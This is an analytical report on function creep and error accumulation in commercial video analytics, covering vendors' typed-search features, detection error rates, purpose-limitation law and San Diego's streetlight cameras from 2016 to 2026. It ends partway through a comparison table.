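# Function creep and error accumulation in commercial video understanding systems

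## How commercial video understanding systems work

A video understanding system is software that automatically extracts objects, people, events or descriptions from video. Vendors usually call it video analytics. Shops, factories, schools, hospitals, city governments and police forces buy it, often for cameras they already own, to count traffic, catch intruders, check that workers wear hard hats or look for stolen cars. Its use raises two connected problems. Function creep occurs when people use a data system beyond its declared purpose without the scrutiny a new system would have received. Error accumulation is the growth of mistakes as outputs pass through successive processing stages, many cameras, large databases and repeated sharing. A city that buys software to count cars and later uses it to trace a person can run into both, because a test of how well it counts cars may be a poor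 guide to how well it finds people.

Ordinary CCTV was limited by human attention. Stanley (2019), in *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance*, a report for the American Civil Liberties Union, pointed out that most recorded video is never watched, and cited US Justice Department advice that a guard's attention to a wall of monitors falls well below acceptable levels after 20 minutes. Software removes that limit. In 2019, vendors were already selling products that they said could detect loiterers, people walking the wrong way and abandoned objects.

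### From the camera to the alert

Suppose a camera over a shop's delivery entrance films a man in a red jacket who walks in at 21:14, puts down a rucksack and leaves.

The first stage is object detection. A model trained on labelled images draws a box around each object it recognises in the frames and gives it a label, such as "person" or "bag", and a score for the strength of the match. The Texas Law Review article *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* describes this as pattern matching, with errors that follow from the training images. For example, a bicycle detector trained without images of motorcycles or scooters may confuse the three. *Surveillance and video analytics* (van Rest, 2015), a report published by the European Commission's research service, lists light, distance to the object, camera angle and the number of objects in the scene among the factors that affect performance,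 and warns buyers that video analytics is "not plug-and-play".

Detection often runs on the camera itself. Babak Behzad, an engineering manager at the American camera company Verkada, said in Stack Overflow's *Why build your own vector DB?* (2025) that streaming all the footage from more than a million cameras would take too much bandwidth. Verkada's cameras therefore detect people and vehicles themselves, cut out a high-quality picture of each one, and send it to the company's servers for heavier processing.

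Tracking then links the boxes from frame to frame, turning several hundred separate detections of the man into one moving object with a path and a duration. Attribute labelling adds descriptions of him, such as "red jacket" and "carrying a bag". Verkada's product sheet *AI-Powered Search and Alerts* lists clothing colour and "gender appearance" for people, and colour, make, model and body damage for vehicles.

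If the man walks on past a second camera, the system may connect the two sightings by re-identification, which matches images of a person across cameras by appearance, without a name. *TRACER* (2025) describes a procedure in which a detector finds every object in a frame and a second model compares each one with the image the user supplied. Stanley noted that this was hard for computers, though not for people, because lighting, background and pose change from one camera to the next and other objects block the view. Verkada now sells re-identification as a finished feature that maps a person's journey across all of a customer's cameras.

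Face and plate matching differ from the other functions because they can attach a name. Face recognition turns a face into a set of numbers and compares it with a watchlist, a stored set of faces or plates that the software checks for matches. A licence plate reader converts the image of a plate into characters, which police can look up in an ownership register, and records the plate, time and place in a searchable database.

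Event rules turn these observations into alerts for guards. A line-crossing rule fires when a tracked person passes a line drawn on the image, and a loitering rule fires when a person stays in a zone longer than a set time. For the rucksack, the rule might fire when a bag has not moved for two minutes with nobody near it. Traditional systems offer a fixed list of events. The list that French law allowed for large public events had eight entries, including abandoned objects, weapons, crowd movements, falls and fires, according to CNIL, the French data protection authority.

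A single frame is enough to identify a person or a vehicle, but recognising someone falling or climbing a fence takes several, so Verkada trained a separate model that combines frames. The research system in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) looks for faces, licence plates, fire, weapons and fights in the same streams, and checks every detection over time before counting it as an event.

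An alert then goes to somebody's phone or control room. In the French scheme, authorised agents had to check each alert before anyone acted on it. Axon, which supplies American police with body cameras and software, launched a similar arrangement called Axon Vision in April 2026. Its operators verify an alert by looking at nearby cameras, according to the trade report *Axon Introduces Three New AI Tools During Opening of Axon Week 2026* (2026). Some products act without human review. In February, Verkada (2026) introduced a feature that detects loitering and automatically plays AI-generated spoken warnings to the person on camera. Each stage takes the previous stage's output as its input, so a wrong box at the first stage can lead to a wrong accusation.

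### Typed questions in place of fixed lists

Until recently, a buyer could search only for things the vendor had included. Vision-language models, which connect images with ordinary language, have changed this. Commercial products use them in two ways.

One method is search by similarity, which Verkada's *Scaling Natural-Language Video Search* describes. Verkada uses an open-source version of CLIP, a model that OpenAI published in 2021, to convert both pictures and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. This version was trained on captioned pictures, two billion of them by Behzad's account, so that a picture and a sentence describing it have similar embeddings. Verkada computes an embedding for each cropped person or vehicle as the footage arrives. When a user types "person wearing a green hat", the system computes an embedding for the phrase, compares it with the stored ones and returns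 the closest matches, without needing a predefined category for green hats.

The other way is to ask a question of a model that answers in words. *VESSI* (Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on crime footage by taking one frame per second and asking the model, for example, "Do you see an act of fighting in the frame?" The program recorded each answer as yes, no or unclear, and saved the highest-scoring yes frames for a human to review. The operator can look for arson instead by changing a word in the question.

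Vendors present this openness as the selling point. When Verkada introduced typed search in 2024, it told customers they were no longer restricted to a predefined list of attributes. A few months later, Verkada's *Introducing AI-Powered Alerts* (2024) announced that customers could turn any typed description into a standing alert on live video. The company's examples include a forklift driver without a hard hat and a "person with light hair and a green tattoo", so a factory that bought the product to detect missing hard hats can also use it to watch for people by their appearance.

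Several competitors sell or have announced something similar:

- Flock Safety is an American company best known for licence plate readers. Flock Safety's *Flock FreeForm* advertises plain-language search over video and plate readers, alerts, and searches of cameras that other organisations share, and states that it works without facial recognition. Police have typed in descriptions of people as well as cars, as 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* reported.
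- Milestone Systems (2026), a Danish maker of video management software, announced typed search in March for release by the end of the year, together with automatic written summaries of footage and a tool that blurs faces and plates. BriefCam, whose analysis software is part of Milestone's range, offers attribute, behaviour, face and plate recognition, both live and on demand.
- Axon Fusus joins existing cameras, body cameras and drones in one police view. Axon has paired it with Lightpost, a plate reader that draws its power from streetlights, according to Stanford Law School's *Charley Moore* (2026), a note on a talk by an Axon product manager.
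- The chip maker Nvidia publishes a blueprint on which other firms can build. NVIDIA's *Transform Video Into Instantly Searchable, Actionable Intelligence with AI Agents and Skills* covers question answering, live alerts, search of archives, and a workflow in which a vision-language model checks the alerts of an older detector.

Typed search has its own weaknesses. Behzad said that a search for a person wearing red can return someone in other colours standing in front of something red. The CLIP model as first deployed processes still images, so Verkada advises customers against relying on it to detect actions, although a search for "person running" works fairly well. Verkada also spent a full quarter researching how to handle negatives such as "not wearing a safety vest", and ended up using a language model to split the query into simpler parts.

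### What the system keeps, and who holds it

The clip of the man in the red jacket can leave several kinds of record: the raw footage, metadata, an alert with its own short recording, and possibly a count, such as 212 people through the door that day. The metadata includes the time, the camera, the labels, perhaps a plate number, and in newer systems the cropped picture and its embedding. Each kind of record can have a different retention period, which is how long it is kept before deletion. The French rules allowed operators to keep recordings of alerts for a year.

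These records differ greatly in what someone can do with them later. Nobody can find the man in the red jacket in a daily count. People can search metadata only for what its labels cover. The holder of raw footage can analyze it with any software they buy later, including software that did not exist when the footage was recorded. Nvidia demonstrates its product by asking an AI agent to find workers climbing ladders in three ten-minute warehouse recordings. According to the Texas Law Review article, police can add analytics to any digital camera system, pick out a suspect and follow that person backwards through the stored video.

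Embeddings are similar to raw footage in this respect, because the system computes them before anyone has asked a question. It does so partly because searching raw footage takes so much computation. *TRACER* estimates that searching five minutes of video from 16 cameras for one object takes about two hours on a server-grade processor if the software has to examine every frame. Verkada computes more than 800 million embeddings a day in advance, so searches return results in seconds. The index makes searching for a person as quick as searching for a lost delivery.

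The system's design determines who holds the records. With an on-site recorder, the buyer keeps everything, and Milestone plans a version of its typed search that needs no internet connection. In a cloud system the vendor holds the data, sometimes on servers rented from a cloud host. Verkada combines local and cloud storage because constant streaming would have reduced video quality and retention. Behzad said that Verkada stores each customer's data separately, encrypts the embeddings under that customer's own key and sends no images to outside AI companies. These are the vendor's own assurances, and they concern access by outsiders. A customer's own administrators can still search for anything that Verkada's filter on inappropriate queries allows.

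Access can also extend beyond the buyer. Fortune (2026) reported that thousands of police agencies in 49 states can search and share Flock's vehicle data. Vendors may also use the footage themselves. Milestone, for example, obtains video from customers under exchange agreements, anonymises it and uses it to train its models.

### False alerts and missed events

Detection and matching both produce a score, and the system reports a result only when the score passes a threshold. A reported result is a true positive if what it reports is there and a false positive if it is not.

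The figures in this example are invented. Of 1,000 clips from the delivery entrance, 20 show an abandoned bag.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Bags found (true positives) | 18 | 12 |
| Bags missed | 2 | 8 |
| False alerts (false positives) | 49 | 8 |
| False positive rate | 49 of 980, or 5% | 8 of 980, or 0.8% |
| Precision | 18 of 67, or 27% | 12 of 20, or 60% |

The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of real events that the system finds. The false positive rate is the share of cases without the target that still trigger an alert. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. Here, raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate and raises precision, but the system misses six more bags, so recall falls from 90% to 60%.

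Precision also depends on how common the target is. If the same camera and software monitor a corridor where only 2 clips in 1,000 show an abandoned bag, and the threshold stays at 0.8, the false positive rate is still 0.8%. The system still produces about eight false alerts per 1,000 clips, but now only about one correct alert, so precision falls from 60% to about 13%.

Commercial products leave much of this choice to the buyer. The camera company Rhombus warns in its help pages that, with a low threshold, the software may report moving branches or birds as people. Verkada's alert tool has a slider running from "precise" to "broad". In the company's example of a search for a person carrying crates without a safety vest, one setting gives an estimated 3 alerts a day and another gives 271. These estimates help a manager avoid too many alerts, but they don't show how many of the 271 are correct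 or how many real cases the setting with 3 would miss.

Cavasin and colleagues measured both kinds of error by checking 5,909 frames by hand. Qwen2.5-VL, the most cautious of their four models, flagged 6.4% of the frames that did not show the activity and found only 25% of those that did. InstructBLIP found 95%, but it also flagged 82% of the frames that did not show the activity. These are small open models, far behind the best of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence of what a current product can achieve. But they show why a vendor's detection rate means little without the false positive rate.

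The wording of a typed question can act like a threshold. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, whether three-second surveillance clips showed anything abnormal. With one general prompt, every alert was correct, but the model found only 4% of the abnormal clips. When the prompt also named behaviours to look for, such as fighting, the model found 53%, and 81% of its alerts were correct. Verkada has a related difficulty. Behzad said that a single fixed threshold works for matching faces, but that scores for typed searches shift with each query, so the software has to set a new threshold every time. A buyer therefore cannot get the error rate for finding green tattoos from a test on hard hats.

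## What function creep means

A factory that bought alerts for missing hard hats and now uses them to watch for one worker has changed the tool's purpose while keeping the same cameras, software and contract. Whether this is function creep depends on the definition, and writers on technology used the term for years without settling on one. The Dutch legal scholar Koops noted in *The concept of function creep* (2021) that hundreds of publications a year used the term and that nobody had analysed it. Koops defined it as a change in a data-processing system's "proper activity" that is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable".

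### The definition, clause by clause

"Proper activity" means what a system is supposed to do, which is narrower than what it can do. A traffic-counting camera also films pedestrians' faces, but nobody installed it for that. There is usually some written evidence of the proper activity in a contract, a council resolution or the notice under the camera. The "system" should include the people who search the footage and the rules they follow, because a new group of users can change what a camera network does even if the software stays the same.

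The word "transformative" separates a new kind of use from more of the same. A city that extends car counting from ten junctions to fifty still has a counting system, but if the same software starts to record which car passed which junction, it becomes a tracking system. Growth alone can sometimes transform a system. One plate reader shows that a car crossed a bridge, while several thousand feeding one database can show where its owner sleeps, works and worships. Koops observed that function creep looks like linear change but is really non-linear.

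"Imperceptibly" is the hardest word to apply. For Koops, function creep differs from innovation because people do not sufficiently acknowledge that the change is transformative and needs discussion. The change can still be public, as when a vendor announces a feature in a press release but presents it as a routine upgrade. It can also be sudden. Many looser definitions include the word "gradual", but his does not, so an overnight software update could qualify. A practical check is whether the new use went through the review that a new system with the same abilities would have faced.

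The change is "therewith contestable" because nobody recognised it as a large one and so nobody had the chance to argue for or against it. Koops treats the label "function creep" as a call for that missing debate, which may end in approval of the change.

Without the clause about acknowledgement, the concept of function creep is too broad. *If we're serious about technology, we need to stop creeping around* (2017), a column by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, quotes the common definition, a gradual widening of use beyond the original intention. It points out that nothing in this definition is intrinsically bad, and that a lot of innovation and art would meet it.

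### Neighbouring terms

Mission creep differs from function creep in that it concerns an organisation's goals rather than its tools. The University of Bristol teaching page *Technology and "Mission Creep"* defines mission creep as "the expansion of a project or mission beyond its original goals". Dekkers (2019) studied Dutch border cameras in *Mobility, control and technology in border areas* and found that one kind of creep can cause the other.

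In August 2012 the Royal Netherlands Marechaussee, which polices the Dutch borders, introduced a smart camera system called Amigo-boras on roads near Belgium and Germany. It helped officers choose which vehicles to stop in checks for irregular migration, identity fraud and people smuggling, the only grounds on which they could start such a check. The responsible minister told parliament that the system would not be automatically connected to databases, except in grave emergencies. That same year he told parliament that the government was looking into using the cameras against crime. Two interviewees told Dekkers that wider use had always been the idea, and that a narrow focus made it easier to get parliamentary approval.

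Officers wanted the change too. They complained that the system's country-based profiles gave them no information they couldn't see for themselves, and one said, "The thing cost millions and we don't use it." In January 2016 the Marechaussee signed an agreement with the police that allowed it to match passing plates against criminal justice data. Officials expected to use the matches in cases including drug, weapons and human trafficking, money laundering, stolen vehicles and missing persons, but they deliberately left any list of uses out of the agreement so that they could add more without signing a new one.

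One interviewee said that nothing had changed, since officers' legal powers were the same. Dekkers disagreed, because officers had always been free to act on a crime they came across during an immigration check, but the cameras were now used to look for vehicles linked to crimes. This new use had unofficially changed the goal of the checks, so function creep had become mission creep. The case also fits Koops's definition closely, even though ministers informed parliament and the parties signed a formal document, because officials described a transformation as no change.

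The American sociologist Gary Marx used the older term "surveillance creep" in the 1980s for the spread of monitoring to new purposes and places. Writers rarely distinguish it from function creep, according to Bøge and Lauritsen (2017), in *Reassembling surveillance creep*. The terms differ mainly in scope. Shops that copy banks by installing cameras spread surveillance without changing any existing system, while a payroll database can gain a new function that involves no surveillance. Bøge and Lauritsen use "surveillance creep" neutrally, and Marx (2015), in *Surveillance Studies*, wrote that surveillance is neither good nor bad until context and conduct make it so.

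Bøge and Lauritsen's example shows how a new use can precede its legal approval. Denmark created a police DNA database in 2000 for serious crimes such as homicide and sexual assault. The rules barred police from registering identified burglars, but a loophole let them store unidentified profiles from any crime scene. Police on the island of Bornholm began to collect cigarette butts and soft-drink bottles after burglaries, using a new laboratory technique that worked on tiny traces. After one early match, prosecutors charged a suspect with 44 counts of burglary and theft, and other districts copied the method. By 2004 the database held more unidentified profiles from burglaries than all other profiles combined. In 2005 Parliament changed the law to let police register identified burglars.

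A dual-use technology suits both civilian and military purposes or, more loosely, both harmless and harmful ones. A product can be dual-use on the day it is sold, whereas function creep happens to a system afterwards. In insider misuse, a person with access breaks the rules for private ends, but the system's official purpose does not change. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) adds the idea of drift, in which a system keeps its stated purpose but leans more and more towards one side of it. For example, a store might keep its cameras "for safety" but come to use them mostly to discipline staff.

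Function creep is hardest to distinguish from openly authorised expansion, because a legislature can approve a large change in small steps. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for tracing the owners of AI agents in China, warns that an authority with permission to trace people for serious crimes may extend this to minor offences and routine surveillance. Requiring legal process helps only while the law itself stays narrow. Each amendment may be public and lawful, but the legislature may never have the debate it would have had if the final version had been proposed at the start.

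### Purpose limitation

European data protection law addresses function creep through purpose limitation, the rule that an organisation may not use personal data collected for one stated purpose for an incompatible one. The Council of Europe's Convention 108 set out the principle in 1981. Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) now includes it and requires the original purposes to be "specified, explicit and legitimate". The article treats archiving in the public interest, research and statistics as compatible purposes, subject to safeguards.

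A new purpose can be different without being incompatible. The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013), by the EU's data protection authorities, said that the principle inhibits mission creep, but also that data already gathered can be genuinely useful for purposes nobody specified at the start. Under Article 6(4) of the GDPR, an organisation needs no compatibility test if it has the person's consent, or if a necessary and proportionate law allows the reuse to protect an objective such as public security. Otherwise it must weigh, among other things:

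- any link between the original purpose and the new one;
- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the people recorded;
- the nature of the data, with more caution for sensitive types such as biometric identification and criminal records;
- the possible consequences for those people;
- safeguards such as encryption or replacing names with codes.

The Law Society of Ireland's *Subjects' data and GDPR* explains that the earlier EU directive contained the same principle without this list. The Working Party had recommended a similar list that included people's reasonable expectations.

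Suppose a shop films its delivery entrance to deter theft. If it also counts the people who pass and keeps only the daily total, the new purpose has little effect on anyone and would probably be compatible with the original one. If the manager uses the same footage to dock the pay of staff who arrive late, most of the factors weigh against compatibility. The link to theft is weak, and employees depend on the shop for their income, would not expect this use, and could lose money.

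The test has two weaknesses as a barrier to function creep. The organisation that wants the new use makes the first assessment, and the factors have no fixed weights, so careful lawyers can disagree. Legislation can also override the test. Police investigating crimes in the EU work under a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive, which likewise permits reuse where the law authorises it and the reuse is necessary and proportionate.

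Britain has widened the legislative route. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added Article 8A to the UK version of the GDPR, formally titled *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The article keeps the five factors but lists cases that organisations must treat as compatible. These include any processing that is authorised by law and necessary to safeguard certain public objectives, such as public security. Ministers can add further cases with Parliament's approval.

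The United States has no equivalent rule that covers police forces, city governments and shops alike. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts how federal agencies reuse records about individuals, with broad exceptions, and some state privacy laws restrict businesses. The law is permissive by default about police cameras in public places. In Police Professional's *Better police surveillance technologies come at a cost*, Professor Rushin explained that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in public, so an officer may note down a plate and look it up without special approval. An automatic reader does this for up to 1,800 plates a minute, and Rushin thought such efficiency was itself becoming a constitutional issue.

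### Is function creep an exception?

Purpose limitation assumes that a system has a purpose from which its users may stray. Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute's lexicon of AI terms, rejects that assumption and calls function creep the "modus operandi" of algorithmic systems. The argument has four main premises:

1. A system's functions depend on how people deploy it as well as on its design. A model that recognises tents in satellite images becomes a way to estimate the population of a refugee camp.
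2. Developers build these systems to be repurposed, and this flexibility is one of their core features.
3. Neither design nor law can reliably hold a system to one use. Nobody controls all its effects in advance, and security agencies have mandates broad enough to override purpose limitation.
4. Powerful institutions decide what counts as the proper purpose. When they call a departure from it "creep", they make a routine event look like an accident and imply that the system is otherwise under control.

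The market for video understanding systems supports the second premise well, since vendors advertise that customers can search for anything they can describe. Bits of Freedom uses the term "inverted function creep" for companies designing for the widest possible use from the start. *The irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep* (Carrigan, 2015) quotes the media scholar Mark Andrejevic, who argued that database tools make repurposing "all but irresistible" because the same techniques can find both suspected terrorists and customers about to switch phone companies.

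Even a system that people can easily repurpose may keep its original use. Bøge and Lauritsen argue that nothing spreads until people adopt it and align laws, software and colleagues with it. EU governments planned to link their national DNA databases by August 2011, but five years later the network was only partly working because of incompatible software, differing DNA profiles and a lack of political majorities. Dekkers, drawing on earlier studies, lists five conditions for function creep: a gap in policy, unmet demand, small steps that set precedents, spare technical capacity, and a political change that supplies a reason. Typed search guarantees the spare capacity, but the other four conditions depend on institutions, which is a reason to think rules can make a difference.

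Kornweitz's broadest example also stretches the concept. When the World Food Programme announced a partnership with the data analytics company Palantir, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the government would think they were passing information to American intelligence. The programme said that Palantir had no access to its aid recipients' data. The danger to the workers was real, but no system had changed what it did, and a definition that includes such cases no longer distinguishes new uses from rumours.

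Much of the disagreement with Koops disappears because he does not define function creep as rare. A change can happen often and still escape scrutiny each time. Kornweitz is more persuasive on the fourth premise. In the Dutch case, officials chose the narrow purpose partly for its effect on parliament, so the declared purpose was a poor guide to what they intended.

Others defend reuse itself. In *Function creep*, Prins (2011) called it an inherent feature of innovation. Buying separate cameras for each purpose would cost more and film people twice. Reuse can also have consent, a legal basis and a vote behind it. This defence is strong where approval comes first and the proposal describes the change fairly. It is weaker for the Danish database, where parliament approved a practice that police had already made normal. Prins also warned that data quality suffers when people use data for a purpose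 other than the one it was collected for, and a vote does not remove that risk. A misread plate hardly affects a traffic count, but when police check plates against a watchlist, it can lead them to stop the wrong driver.

### Four test cases

Suppose a city uses a traffic camera once, under a judge's warrant, to investigate a murder. This is not function creep, because the judge examines the new use and the camera goes back to monitoring traffic the next day. It would be function creep if such requests became routine and the city began to keep footage longer to serve them, without deciding again what the cameras were for. San Diego's streetlights, installed to collect traffic and parking data, became a regular source of police evidence in this way.

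Suppose a doorbell company offers a feature that finds lost dogs on neighbours' cameras, and the same software could find people. The ability alone is closer to dual use than to function creep as Koops defines it, because the system's activity has not changed. Such an ability is realistic. Nguyen, Stoykova and Arazo (2025), in *Emergent AI Surveillance*, trained object-search models on data sets without people and then tested them on finding the same person in different images. The models scored up to 87.2% on mean average precision, which measures how high the correct matches rank in the results. One of them was CLIP, whose earlier training on captioned web pictures probably helped, but commercial products start from the same kind of model. If the company or its customers began to search for people with the dog feature, that would be a clear case of function creep, since the cameras and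 the search box would look the same as before.

A police officer who searches plate records to follow a former partner, as some officers have done, commits insider misuse. The search is a serious abuse but not function creep, because the department forbids it and nobody would defend it as a function, so the database's proper activity does not change. The distinction affects the remedy, since audit logs and prosecution address people who break the rules, while function creep often involves people who follow them. If a department knew of such searches and let them continue, the case would be harder to classify, because a tolerated practice eventually becomes part of what a system does.

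In the last case, a council votes, after a public hearing, to let police use its traffic cameras to look for suspects. This is a transformative change, but it counts as authorised expansion because the council has acknowledged it and opponents have had the chance to contest it. It may still be unwise, and in Europe it would still need a legal basis. It would be function creep if the council had approved a "software upgrade" in a list of contract renewals, with the suspect search described in an annex that no member discussed.

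## San Diego's streetlight cameras, 2016 to 2026

San Diego comes close to the last of those cases, in which a council approves a suspect search described in an annex. In 2016 the city bought street lamps with cameras, mostly to save energy. Police began to use the cameras two years later, and the city shut them down in 2020 after a public dispute. The council then passed an ordinance requiring public review and a council vote before the city buys surveillance technology or changes its use. Under that law it approved a second set of cameras, with licence plate readers, in 2023. In November 2026 it voted to end their use.

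### What the council approved in 2016

In its *Request for Council Action* (2016), San Diego's Environmental Services Department asked the City Council to let the city borrow $30,273,755 over 13 years from General Electric's finance arm and sign a purchase agreement with Current, a GE subsidiary. The money would convert about 14,000 outdoor lamps to LEDs. Staff expected to repay the loan with rebates and electricity savings of about $2.4 million a year. Their summary listed longer-lasting lamps, better light and easier maintenance among the benefits, and did not mention cameras.

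The draft ordinance was slightly broader than the summary and listed "traffic control, parking optimization, and public safety" as other possible uses for the poles. The contract's exhibits, much further into the same bundle, specified that each sensor node would hold microphones and up to two high-definition cameras "for human consumption", plus two low-resolution ones for the software. They also required "No externally visible cameras". The schedule of services included vehicle, parking and pedestrian counts, "Public Safety", and a "Situational Awareness" service that would give officials and local businesses photos and video from the previous seven days. GE could send new analytics to nodes already on the poles. The city would get the data services free for 12 months, and it agreed to introduce GE's representatives to its departments to help find budgets for continued use.

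Under the contract, the city owned "Source Data", meaning whatever the sensors recorded, but gave GE a perpetual and irrevocable licence to use it as far as the law allowed. GE owned "Processed Data", meaning whatever its software derived from the recordings, but declined to guarantee that the results would be accurate or reliable. The San Diego City Attorney's Office's *Report on Intelligent Cities Street Lights* (2020) later stressed that Processed Data identified nobody. For example, the data described a red car only as a vehicle of a certain size, passing at a certain time and speed. GE Current told the city that it had not sold any of this data.

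The council approved the agreement unanimously on 13 December 2016. According to *San Diego, Street Smarts and Surveillance* (Goodman and Paul, 2020), councillors did not question the cameras or the data terms, and the project director stressed to the press that the cameras were not currently capturing video. In the launch press release (reproduced in SoundThinking's *San Diego to Deploy World’s Largest Smart City IoT Platform*), a city official compared the network to an app store. The city eventually put nodes on about 3,200 lights. Some documents give 4,200, apparently because they include a final phase of 1,000 that was still to come in 2020.

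### From one killing to routine use

In August 2018, a homicide detective at the scene of a killing in the Gaslamp district noticed an unusual streetlight. Bloomberg Law's *Camera-Equipped ‘Smart’ Streetlights Spark a Privacy Standoff* (2020) quotes Jeffrey Jordon of the San Diego police: "We had no idea what the quality of video would be." The footage cleared a man police had arrested for murder, according to Slashdot's *San Diego's Police Are Using Video from 'Smart' Streetlights*, which summarises reporting by the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. The police had direct access to the network before the end of the year.

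A written police procedure took effect in March 2019, seven months after the first request. It limited access to trained and authorised staff, required a log of searches, and barred the use of zoom, facial recognition and licence plate readers on the streetlights. It did not list the crimes that justified a search. The department decided each case itself and treated the severity of the crime as one consideration among several.

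By August 2019, police had used the video in more than 140 investigations, with as many as 20 in a month (Los Angeles Times, 2019). That September, a year after detectives had started using the video, slides that the City of San Diego (2019) prepared for a public meeting presented benefits such as reduced gun violence. In January 2020, the City Attorney's Office broke down the first 246 cases. They included 79 serious collisions and hit-and-runs, 44 homicides or attempted homicides, 36 robberies or burglaries, 33 armed assaults and 13 sexual assaults. Critics cited the 11 vandalism cases and one illegal dumping case in the breakdown as evidence that police had stretched the idea of a serious crime.

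The streetlights were doing badly at their original function by comparison. In May, Planetizen (2020) relayed a report that only about a dozen of the 3,000 lights were producing information. This presumably meant traffic and parking data, since police had been retrieving video for almost two years. The city hoped to connect five to ten more sensors a week. Voice of San Diego, a local news site, concluded that the lights had become mostly a tool for police.

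### The police case

The best evidence for the police's use of the cameras comes from individual cases. After robbers in disguise murdered a shop owner in October 2018, police used streetlight video to trace one of them for ten blocks, until he took off his mask. In another case, a driver ran a red light, killed a woman in another car and blamed her husband, who was driving it. The video showed that the husband was not at fault. After a fatal shooting at a Church's Chicken restaurant in November 2019, police circulated a streetlight image of a getaway car, and the image led to an arrest.

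The cameras also recorded a sheriff's deputy fatally shooting a man who was running away from a jail. Prosecutors used the images to convict the deputy, who received a 12-year sentence in May 2026. This account comes from *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune news article republished by PANA, an advocacy group that campaigned against the cameras. The conviction is awkward for both sides because evidence against an officer came from a system that civil rights groups wanted to remove.

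The totals are weaker evidence. The San Diego City Attorney's Office's *10 Things You Should Know About Smart Streetlights* (2020) said that the footage had helped solve more than 200 crimes. The office's longer report, dated the same day, said that police had requested footage in more than 200 investigations and that it had helped solve more than 100 crimes. The fact sheet seems to have counted requests as solved crimes.

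Later police figures differ again. The San Diego Police Department's *Cases Using Streetlight Footage* counts 322 uses before the shutdown, of which detectives called 185 critical or helpful. The department's *Surveillance Impact Report*, written to support the second set of cameras, gives about 400 uses. It says that 100 of those crimes would have gone unsolved without the video, that the video significantly helped in another 100, and that it may have made no difference in the rest. The success rate is therefore about 57% in the first document and about 50% in the second, but both rates rest on the detectives' own judgement, and neither document compares these investigations with similar ones that had no video.

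Until at least 2020, software errors mattered little to police investigations because officers watched the recordings themselves, so a mistake in counting cars could not implicate the wrong person in a homicide. Plate readers later changed that because they can misread a plate.

### The protests and the shutdown

The issue became a citywide controversy after the protests that followed the killing of George Floyd. In June 2020 Voice of San Diego obtained police records showing that investigators had used the network at least 35 times over five days in late May and early June. They were mostly looking into vandalism, looting, and objects thrown at police or passing vehicles.

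The five-day figure for the 35 requests is more reliable than the two weeks given by the website VCANA Global, because Voice of San Diego worked from the records and Goodman and Paul repeat its figure. The longer period may come from confusion with the length of the protests. IEEE Spectrum described the offences as felony vandalism, while Goodman and Paul wrote that police were also investigating misdemeanours. In either case, officers were now searching footage of political demonstrations, a use nobody had discussed in 2016.

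The contract expired that same month. Ubicquia, which had bought the streetlight business from GE, agreed to keep the cameras on for the police, and the police department was reportedly willing to pay about $7 million to run the sensors for a few years. In September the city deactivated all sensor services on the 3,200 lights, according to Wray (2020) in *San Diego switches off streetlight sensors pending regulation*, and a mayoral spokesperson said the lights could no longer transmit data. Mayor Kevin Faulconer, who supported the cameras, blamed the council for failing to provide a policy.

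Goodman and Paul found that the cameras were still on. They drew power from the same supply as the lamps, so the city could not disable them without turning off the lights, and the vendor would not fix this until the city had met its financial commitments. Both accounts can be true, because the nodes stored video on their own drives and could have kept recording and overwriting it while the city had no way to retrieve it.

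The city had had a less drastic option for at least ten months. In November 2019 the City Attorney's Office told the mayor and council that they could set video storage to zero, so that the nodes sent only coded traffic data. Portland, Oregon, already ran the same GE equipment that way, only for planning. San Diego could also have stopped paying Genetec, whose software retrieved the video for police. Either step would have ended police use and kept the traffic function, but the city left storage at five days.

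### Hidden creep, or a use written into the contract?

Goodman and Paul wrote that the data gathering was in plain sight and that the likelihood of police use was written into the contract from the start. They called this "the opposite story" from the one many people in San Diego told, in which a lighting project secretly became a surveillance network. The exhibits support their account well. They described video for people to watch, listed a public safety service, and promised compatibility with video management systems such as Genetec's. Xconomy's *GE Plans a Sale as San Diego Smart City Project Nears Completion* reported in June 2018 that Current had already tried out ShotSpotter, which helps police locate gunfire, on the city's lights. The report came two months before the killing that is usually given as the start of police use.

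The City Attorney's Office relied on the same passages to defend the city. Asked what the council had been told, it quoted the ordinance and emphasized the words "public safety."

The other reading is based on how people behaved. The police did not propose the project. The Sustainability Department chose the camera sites for planning purposes, such as making crossings safer and directing drivers to parking spaces. Detectives found the cameras by chance and did not know what the cameras recorded. Erik Caldwell, a city official, later said that the city should have communicated better about "a change in the use of the data", and that one could argue it should have thought this through from the beginning. The term "public safety" was also vague enough to include helping ambulances through traffic.

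The contract made police use possible, but the behaviour shows that nobody had decided on it. By Koops's definition, this was function creep. A phrase in an ordinance and a line in a price list gave no one a real chance to object to detectives searching the footage. Goodman and Paul are right, however, about where the failure lay. No one had to hide anything, because the exhibits were in the council's own papers. If one councillor had asked who could watch the video, and for what, the debate might have started four years earlier.

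### The ordinance and the second set of cameras

The council gave its first approval to a surveillance ordinance on 10 November 2020, again unanimously. The draft followed Oakland's law and added requirements, including an annual report covering departments' data sharing, the race of the people under surveillance, and unauthorised access. It also created an advisory board. Six employee unions, including the police union, then used their right to review the text, and the ordinance took effect only in September 2022. The council later amended it to give departments more time to submit tools they already owned and to narrow the range of technology it covered.

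The police made the first large request under the city's surveillance ordinance. They proposed 500 new streetlight cameras with built-in plate readers, published an impact report and held community meetings. The council approved the programme in 2023. Ubicquia supplied the cameras, and Flock Safety supplied the plate-reading service. The new system had little in common with the original one apart from the poles.

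| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Department that proposed it | Environmental Services | Police |
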